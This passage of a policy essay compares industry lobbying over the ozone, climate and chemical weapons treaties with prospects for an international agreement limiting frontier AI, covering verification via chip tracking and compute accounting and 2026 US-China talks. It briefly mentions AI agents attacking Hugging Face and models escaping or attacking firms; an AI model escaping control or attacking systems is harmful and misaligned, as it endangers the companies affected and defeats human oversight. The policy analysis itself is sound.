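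BP left the Global Climate Coalition in October 1996. Its head, John Browne, acknowledged the growing scientific agreement on climate change in a speech the following May and announced an investment in solar power. Shell had also become more conciliatory, and some insurers, who expected to pay for storm damage, openly supported a strong agreement. Falkner thinks these divisions mattered in the international talks. Industry was already divided at the Berlin conference of 1995, so governments that wanted binding targets could consult its more moderate members. The conference agreed to negotiate commitments for industrialised countries. In the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, those countries promised to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012.

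The divisions had much less effect in Washington. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which rejected any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The GCC had helped the sponsors gather support. But a unanimous vote must have included many senators the GCC had not needed to persuade, so the resolution is better evidence of their concern over competition from developing countries than of the GCC's influence.

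BP's departure from the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) did not weaken the group's campaign. The GCC's spending peaked at more than $2 million in 1997, the year after BP left, and a related group launched a $13 million advertising campaign that September. The American Petroleum Institute had represented all the major oil companies in the GCC from the start, so the industry remained represented without BP.

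The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, but President Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 opponents can always block a treaty. The companies that might have offset the GCC's influence were poorly placed to do so. BP and Shell were European, renewable energy firms were small, and Falkner describes the insurers' lobbying as naive and inexperienced. President George W. Bush withdrew from the protocol in March 2001. Official talking points for a meeting with the GCC that June credited his decision partly to the group's advice. They are weak evidence that the advice was decisive, because officials had some reason to flatter the group and Bush's administration already opposed such rules.

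Ford, DaimlerChrysler, General Motors and Texaco all left the GCC between December 1999 and February 2000. Shareholders and campaigners had put pressure on the members. One GCC official also told Brulle that many American firms had turned to other matters because they thought the Senate would never ratify the treaty, so the departures were partly a result of the GCC's success. The GCC reorganised in March 2000 as a body made up only of trade associations, which are less exposed to pressure from customers and shareholders than car makers are. It announced on 29 January 2002 that it had disbanded.

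### Companies that gain from a costly climate rule

In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Amanda Kennard uses a version of the theory of raising rivals' costs to explain why a company such as BP might support a rule that increases its own costs. In her model, two firms sell the same product and offer campaign money to a policymaker, who then chooses how strict a climate rule should be. The rule adds more to one firm's cost per unit than to the other's. With the model's simple demand curve, the price rises by a third of the two firms' combined increase in cost per unit.

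If the rule adds $1 a unit to one firm's costs and $3 to the other's, the price rises by about $1.33, so the first firm earns 33 cents more on each unit and also sells more. If the rule instead added $2 and $3, the price would rise by about $1.67 and both firms would lose. A firm therefore gains only if its own cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. A foreign competitor that escapes the rule holds the price down, so with one such competitor, the firm gains only if its cost rises by less than a third as much as its domestic rival's.

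Kennard tested the idea on a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it stalled in the Senate. She counted a firm as a supporter only if it had both reported lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. She estimated competitors' costs from their locations, assuming that firms in areas with coal reserves or coal-fired electricity would pay more. The full list had 8,216 publicly traded firms, but missing data reduced the main analyses to 2,722 and 531.

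Firms whose competitors were in high-cost places were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure of competitors' costs was associated with about a 70% higher probability of support. Support was rare, so this was a rise from roughly 8 firms in 1,000 to 14. A firm's own location made little difference. Kennard warns that these are only correlations, and that a company's address is a rough guide to where it uses energy.

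The finding helps to explain why a few companies support regulation that their competitors oppose. The American aluminium producer Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda, which relied on coal, opposed it. But nearly all the companies in the study did not get involved, and the few supporters could not get the bill through the Senate.

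### The chemical industry and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons. Many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. For example, ballpoint pen ink can contain solvents that are also used to make mustard gas, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The convention therefore allows peaceful production but, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33*, requires commercial firms to declare what they make and admit international inspectors.

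The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, still campaigned for ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 193 member companies had more than 90% of the country's capacity to make basic chemicals, according to *Industry, business support CWC*. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes one of the association's leaders as saying that senators were surprised that his industry supported the treaty.

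Part of the reason was that the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. Negotiators had meant this to pressure rogue states, but it would have applied to American exporters too if the Senate had refused to ratify. *Industry strongly supports CWC* reports that the association estimated this put $600 million of sales a year at risk. The convention was due to take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States, so if the Senate rejected it, companies would avoid inspections but lose exports.

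American firms already faced strict export controls, and the association argued that the treaty would bring other countries up to the same standard. ICCA, the industry's international body, later argued similarly that controls should apply universally so that they would not distort competition.

Industry representatives had also helped to draft the rules on inspections and confidential information, and the resulting annex on confidentiality is as legally binding as the convention's main text, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The industry feared that inspectors would reveal manufacturing secrets, a problem that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) examined for Congress in 1993. More intrusive inspections catch more cheating but put more secrets at risk, though companies can reduce the risk by preparing for visits. Thousands of American companies came under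 the treaty in some way, but only about 140 expected routine inspections.

Businesses disagreed about the treaty. Some small business owners complained about the burden, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association hoped to sell more chemicals to countries such as Iran. The association replied that American export controls would still apply. Not all small firms shared the critics' view. *Business backs the CWC* quotes support from an association of 260 specialty chemical makers, most of them small.

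The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* attributes the moderate Republicans' votes to the support of George Bush and Bob Dole and to Clinton's promise to withdraw if the spread of chemical weapons threatened American security. The industry's support made it harder to argue that the convention would ruin American business, but it may not have changed many votes.

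### How far AI resembles these cases

The table compares the three treaties with a possible agreement to limit frontier AI.

| | Ozone | Climate | Chemical weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available substitutes | Yes, at a higher price | None that could fully replace fossil fuels | Hardly needed, because peaceful production stayed legal | None for greater capability, but existing models would remain on sale |
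| Number of producers | Fewer than six major ones | Firms in every major industry | Thousands affected, about 140 facing routine inspection | Few at the frontier, many behind it |
| Verifiability | Fairly easy, with few factories and good production records | Harder, with emissions from countless sources | Declarations and inspections, which critics thought inadequate | Easier for large data centres than for what runs in them |
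| Gains for early supporters | Sales of new chemicals | Market share for firms with low adjustment costs | Continued exports and a say in the inspection rules | Possibly reputation and lower compliance costs |

On substitutes, a general slowdown in AI looks more like the climate case than the ozone one. DuPont could offer its customers another gas, but a developer that has to delay its next model has no new product to sell instead. Nvidia's position would be closer to a coal company's, because a slowdown would reduce demand for its main product. A narrow ban, such as one on models that help build biological weapons, would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most developers do not want to sell that ability, so they would lose little beyond the cost of testing and inspection.

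AI most resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers. A few companies train the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer chip suppliers. But this concentration may not last. Small chemical firms could not afford the factories needed to make substitutes, whereas a small AI developer can download an open-weight model or train its own on a competitor's answers. Falling computing costs also let more firms reach any given level of capability. An agreement limited to today's leaders would soon leave out some important producers.

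Verifying an AI agreement would combine features of the ozone and chemical weapons cases. Inspectors could count advanced chips much as governments counted tonnes of CFCs. Chip counts would be less informative, though, because better training methods get more capability out of the same chips, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it. To learn what a data centre is being used for, inspectors would need access to a developer's secrets, as they do in a chemical plant. The Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex suggests that companies may accept this if they help write the rules. But AI developers have more to lose from a leak, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets a finished product.

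It is hardest to find an AI company that would gain as DuPont expected to. Compulsory outside evaluations might cost a developer that already pays for them less than they would cost its competitors, but Kennard's model requires a large advantage in costs that grow with sales, and evaluations are mostly a fixed cost. Foreign developers outside the agreement would reduce the gain further. The chemical industry's reason for supporting the weapons ban may be easier to reproduce, since it depended on enough other countries joining and on a penalty for companies whose governments stayed out, rather than on a new product.

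Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because its costs would fall on a concentrated group while its benefits were spread widely. Limits on frontier AI would similarly place most of the immediate cost on developers, chip makers and cloud providers, while everyone would share the reduction in risk, including people who would never lobby for it. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Falkner said he began his career by treating each environmental problem as having its own structure. Three treaties are too few to show which structural differences mattered most.

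## What the divisions mean for an international agreement on AI

At Kyoto in 1997, American negotiators accepted emission cuts in a treaty that the Senate was unlikely to ratify. An agreement on AI could fail in the same way. The United States would have to settle on terms with China and other countries that enough senators, officials and companies at home would also accept.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

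The political scientist Robert Putnam called this situation a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Governments negotiate with each other at one level, and at the other each needs domestic groups to ratify the result. For Putnam, ratification can be a formal vote or the informal consent of anyone whose cooperation an agreement needs, such as a ministry or an industry. A country's "win-set" is the set of all agreements that its domestic groups would ratify. Negotiators can reach a workable agreement only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

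A large win-set makes agreement easier but can lead to worse terms for a country, because the other side knows how much that country could accept. A negotiator with a small win-set can truthfully say that the legislature will refuse anything more. If the win-set is too small, though, no agreement is possible.

Suppose the United States and China negotiate over the percentage by which both will cut the planned growth of computing for frontier training. China would accept cuts of 20% to 60%, because smaller ones would barely affect the American lead. If AI firms stayed out of the debate, American domestic groups would accept cuts of up to 30%. Support from frontier developers would raise that limit by 10 percentage points, and opposition from a large chip maker would lower it by 15.

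| What American firms do | Largest cut the US would ratify | Cuts both countries would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 20% to 30% |
| Frontier developers support cuts | 40% | 20% to 40% |
| A chip maker opposes cuts | 15% | None |
| Both | 25% | 20% to 25% |

In this example, the split among firms saves the agreement but weakens it. The sizes of the two effects are invented, and a slightly stronger campaign by the chip maker would leave no overlap.

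Real agreements cover several subjects, so a negotiator can also win over an opponent with a concession on another subject. Nvidia might accept limits on training if the same agreement reopened the Chinese market to its best chips. But Anthropic wants those chips kept out of China, so this concession could lose Anthropic's support.

Foreign governments can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise. In each country some officials already wanted the promised policy but could not get it adopted alone, and the other country's promise helped them. American developers that want a compulsory wait between models would get similar help if China offered to impose the same wait.

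The legal form of an agreement determines whose consent matters. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators who vote. A president can make a lesser agreement without the Senate, and a company with access to the president then has more influence than one with allies in Congress. But such an agreement cannot by itself create new legal duties for American developers, and the next president can drop it. Putnam noted that a chief negotiator can refuse an agreement that both countries would ratify. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, so the support of several developers may not be enough even if Congress comes to agree with them.

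### Three kinds of agreement

The firms that gain and lose depend heavily on what an agreement requires.

| Agreement | Likely to gain | Likely to lose | Would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Firms that a badly controlled model might attack | Developers with frequent or embarrassing accidents | Developers, and cloud providers that notice misuse |
| Shared testing standards | Developers that sell in many countries, and firms that carry out tests | Open-weight developers, and small firms that had no testing duties before | Developers, which must give testers access |
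| Verified limits on training or computing | Developers some way behind the frontier | Chip makers, cloud providers and the leading developers | All three, and chip manufacturers |

Incident reporting should be the easiest provision to agree on. Large developers already have to report serious incidents under state laws and the EU's AI Act, so most of the extra work would fall on governments, which would pass the reports to one another. Developers might still object that a detailed account of how a model escaped could help a foreign intelligence service attack them.

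The hardest part of an international agreement on AI is deciding which incidents it should cover. Anthropic's leaked bill covered only catastrophes with mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Amodei pointed out in September that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. An international duty with a threshold that high would not have covered the attack, even though it moved him towards supporting pacing. A lower threshold would give governments more warnings but expose more company secrets.

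Shared testing standards could save developers money. If five markets each required a separate test costing $4 million, a developer would pay $20 million to sell in all of them, but only $4 million if each government accepted the others' results. Relative to revenue, the saving would be larger for a small exporter than for Google. But a shared standard would add a new cost for a small firm that sells in a country with no testing law. Developers would also compete over what the tests cover, since a company whose own methods became the standard would have little to change.

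Governments could share the methods and scores of their AI tests but not all the questions, because a good test of whether a model helps to build biological weapons contains some of the dangerous knowledge it tests for. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on the technical means of verification.

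Limits on training would meet the strongest opposition, though its strength would depend on what the agreement limits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on the pacing proposals, says Amodei considered two approaches. One would limit the computing power that developers use for research into greater capabilities. The other, which Amodei now prefers, would let a qualified agency block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh says a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, while a capability threshold would not.

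A chip maker such as Nvidia therefore has much less reason to fight capability thresholds than limits on computing, and would probably resist them less. But capability thresholds are harder to verify internationally. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, whereas to check a capability they have to test the model itself, including unreleased versions, and trust that the developer has shown them its best one.

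### Why verification depends on chip and cloud firms

A government that limits its own developers needs some assurance that its rival is doing the same. The essay *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, and cites the inspection technology behind nuclear agreements. Much of the information needed to verify limits on AI belongs to a few companies.

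Inspectors would start by counting advanced chips. TSMC knows how many it has made, and Nvidia knows how many it has sold and to whom. The records get much worse after the first sale, as the smuggling investigations of 2026 showed.

The parties to an agreement would then need to know where the chips are. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety urged the White House to require location verification on advanced AI chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres of cable away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that its owner cannot copy to another machine, and only the chip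 maker can build in that key.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are being used for. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A data centre with 100,000 such processors could reach it in 29 days, and one with 20,000 in about 145. A monthly limit on each data centre would therefore be easy to evade, and inspectors would have to add up a developer's use across sites and over time. Cloud providers keep that information for billing, but it would not be enough to identify training. Processors do much the same arithmetic when they answer customers' questions, so a developer could disguise some training as ordinary service.

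This gives chip makers and cloud providers influence even if they never lobby. It is an example of what Falkner calls technological power. If the only company able to build a feature says it is impossible, negotiators cannot require it unless they have experts who can contradict the company. Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must act together. He offered to share information, and Nvidia already has its own tracking software. A company that helps design the tracking can make it effective, but it can also keep the costs to its own business low.

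Cloud providers would have a conflict of interest if an agreement relied on their records. Google, for example, would be reporting on itself and on Anthropic, its customer and competitor. An independent inspector would need to be able to check the records against electricity use or counts of the machines.

Tracking by American companies would also worry China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking for advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese buyers who fear that Washington can watch or disable a processor have a reason to buy from Huawei instead, so tracking could reduce Nvidia's sales. It could also leave inspectors able to monitor fewer chips, since Huawei's would need a separate tracking system, which American officials would distrust just as Beijing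 distrusts Nvidia's.

### What companies say about restraint between states

In November Amodei described the third step of his plan, coordination with authoritarian states, as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomed the American government's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

Anthropic explains the condition in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. The company argues that democracies must lead in AI, that their greatest advantage is in computing, and that they should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. On this view, a large lead makes restraint safer because the leading country can slow down for a while and still stay ahead. But access to advanced chips is probably what China would most want in exchange for accepting limits. If the United States refuses to discuss chips, it has to offer something else or persuade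 China that the danger alone justifies the limits.

Amodei's support for a full stop is more limited than his support for pacing. His November essay rejected a pause, but a week later he said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against the United States delaying alone (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred a mixture of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. The two statements are compatible, because he can support a pause on conditions he doubts anyone will meet. Such support commits Anthropic to little unless the company also works to meet those conditions.

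OpenAI's leaders have been more open about including China, as Chris Lehane was in May, but less specific about enforcement. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as developers proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

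Huang starts from the premise that America must win the competition over AI. The first principle he gave the Senate was that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". This is the core of his case for selling to China, where Nvidia's absence leaves customers to Chinese chip makers. Such sales would favour restraint in one respect, because if Chinese data centres ran on American chips, inspectors would have one kind of hardware to track instead of two. But the sales would also give Chinese developers more computing power, which limits on training are supposed to control, and buyers might refuse chips that foreigners could track.

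A government can support the voluntary White House Accord while it negotiates an international agreement. David Sacks argues that the Accord is better than waiting for such an agreement. He is right that companies can improve their controls now and that negotiations between states could take years. But the Accord does not bind Chinese developers, so the objection that American companies would fall behind if they slowed down alone still applies.

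### The argument that China would not slow down

Opponents of many different AI rules argue that China would keep developing AI while American companies complied. Trump's administration uses this argument against a coordinated slowdown, and Amodei uses it against a pause by the United States alone. In July the signatories of the open letter on open-weight models made a version of it, warning that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems. The Global Climate Coalition similarly argued that developing countries had to accept limits before the United States did.

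Fear that China will overtake the United States supports opposite policies on chip exports. Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Chinese Communist Party was mobilising vast resources to catch up with and surpass the United States. Feith (2026) argued to the Senate Banking Committee that export controls protect American advantages. Nvidia replies that controls push China to develop its own chips.

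How strong the argument is depends on how much a rule slows American developers. Suppose that Chinese developers are eight months behind, as a Commerce Department analysis found in the spring of 2026, and that both countries are now advancing at the same speed. If a rule slows American developers to a fraction r of that speed and Chinese developers do not slow down at all, the lead disappears after

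8 / (1 − r) months.

If audits slowed development by 2% (r = 0.98), the lead would last 400 months. Adding a 60-day wait to a 120-day development cycle would cut the speed to two-thirds, and the lead would last 24 months. With a 90-day wait, it would last about 19 months. The argument is therefore weak against reporting and testing duties, but quite strong against a long slowdown by one country.

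Chinese developers would probably slow down too if they now rely on copying American models. If a share d of their progress depends on American progress, the formula becomes

8 / ((1 − d)(1 − r)) months.

If half of Chinese developers' progress depends on copying American models, the American lead under a 60-day wait lasts 48 months instead of 24. This makes it hard to argue both that China is catching up by distilling American models and that it would race ahead if American companies slowed down. *America First* asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since the need for coordination rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake it. The formula overstates that risk in one respect, because copying only helps a developer that is behind. As Chinese developers closed the gap, they would have less to copy and would depend more on their own research. Nobody knows with any confidence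 how much of their progress depends on copying, and a different estimate of the lead would change every figure.

Chinese firms also have different interests. Moonshot and DeepSeek need more computing than they can easily get, so they would gain from an agreement that gave them access to American chips. A freeze at today's level would hurt them by preserving the American lead, but a limit well above their current models would hardly affect them for a while. American export controls protect Huawei's AI chips from competition with Nvidia in China, so Huawei would lose if an agreement reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia.

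Chinese AI companies have less freedom than American ones to oppose their government in public, though officials who want them to succeed may still listen to them in private. Since August 2023, many public generative AI services in China have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules are largely about political content and social stability, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would slow frontier research, but they do contradict the claim that China leaves its AI developers alone.

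### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The two governments had begun to talk about safety before the dispute over pacing. Axios reported that in May the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they would establish some kind of safety protocol, but said this was possible only because the United States held the lead. If the United States will negotiate only while it is ahead, an agreement depends on the other government being willing to negotiate while behind.

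President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, published in People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication.

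Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the White House's version. It includes the same dialogue and channel as the Chinese list, but says that both countries agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each government would tell the other. Until these points are settled, the governments can use the channel to communicate but have no duty to report anything, so an official could hide an accident without breaking the agreement.

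The leaders also differed about the danger. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. Xi's statement may be sincere, but it also suits China, which is behind, because general safeguards would restrain the Americans at least as much as the Chinese.

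The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The American rule on Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad took effect the same day. The timing fits Amodei's approach of combining safety talks with strict export controls, though nothing suggests that he was the reason for it.

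The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Without a definition of "involved", the agreement could cover both an officer who approves every target and one who switches on a group of drones that then choose their own targets.

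None of these understandings requires a company to do anything, so AI firms had little reason to oppose them. That makes them weak evidence of how firms would react to an agreement that placed real burdens on them. They do show that two rivals can agree on communication and leave the difficult definitions for later. IFP recommends that the American government use the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures.

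### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, and its treatment of private companies narrowed during the negotiations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, which is not a member, took part in the negotiations and signed on the first day, as did the United Kingdom and the EU.

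An early draft of the convention covered both public and private bodies. The final text requires countries to apply its duties to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a country must address the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The convention also leaves out national defence, lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, and exempts most research on systems not yet in use.

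In Putnam's terms, the drafters made the win-sets overlap by letting each country decide the disputed point for itself. The EU could apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, and the United States could sign without promising that Congress would regulate anyone. Two countries can therefore both comply while one demands a great deal of its developers and the other almost nothing. That may be tolerable in a treaty on human rights, where each country's citizens benefit from their own government's efforts. It would defeat the purpose of an agreement on pacing, because no country would slow down in exchange for measures its rival could choose freely.

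Governments' role in these changes is much better documented than that of companies. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in January 2023 that negotiators had moved the drafting to a closed group at the request of the United States, which shut out the civil society organisations that had been following it. A year later he reported that the European Commission was preparing to resist an American-led attempt to exempt the private sector. Technology companies benefited from the result, and campaigners accused governments of putting industry first. But reports of the negotiations identify the American delegation, not any particular company, as the source of the demand. The delegation may have been protecting companies, or may have wanted a text that needed no new legislation.

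### Rivalry between states as the main obstacle

If governments refuse limits mainly because they fear each other, splits among firms may matter little. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks treat the competition as zero-sum, believing that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI will win. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) wrote that the September debate over slowing down was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about AI itself.

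Several events of 2026 support this view. The heads of three leading developers asked for slower progress and did not persuade Trump. Both parties in Congress pressed ahead with chip controls despite opposition from one of the world's richest companies. At Huang's hearing, Tim Scott told the Senate Banking Committee that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren called for limits on AI development and attacked chip sales to China at the same hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript. A senator can evidently want restraint at home and still treat China as an adversary, so a change of opinion about AI would not by itself end the rivalry.

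AI firms both react to America's rivalry with China and influence how officials respond to it. Anthropic and Nvidia both tell officials that America must lead, and each draws the conclusion that suits its business. Their lobbying may not have created the fear of China, but it gives officials respectable reasons to act on that fear in different ways. Huang's access to Trump also shows that a company can influence what the president regards as the national interest, at least on chip sales.

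Rivalry between the United States and China looks like a larger obstacle to limits on training than opposition from AI firms. Even if every American AI firm supported a verified limit, Washington would still want proof that China was complying, and Beijing would still want something in return for accepting permanent second place. If the two governments trusted each other but the firms' positions stayed the same, Nvidia and the cloud providers would have strong reasons to fight a limit on computing, but several frontier developers and a public that favours caution would oppose them. For shared testing standards, firms could easily be the larger obstacle, because such standards give little away to a rival and firms care a great deal about their details.

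Rivals can still reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while preparing to fight each other, partly because satellites let each side count the other's launchers. Both also believed that nuclear war would be a disaster. Trump does not seem to believe anything similar about AI, and that may be as great an obstacle as his wish to beat China. Where leaders do fear the same outcome, rivalry makes them demand better verification. The verification tools would take years to build, and chip makers could delay them long before governments had agreed on any limit to verify.
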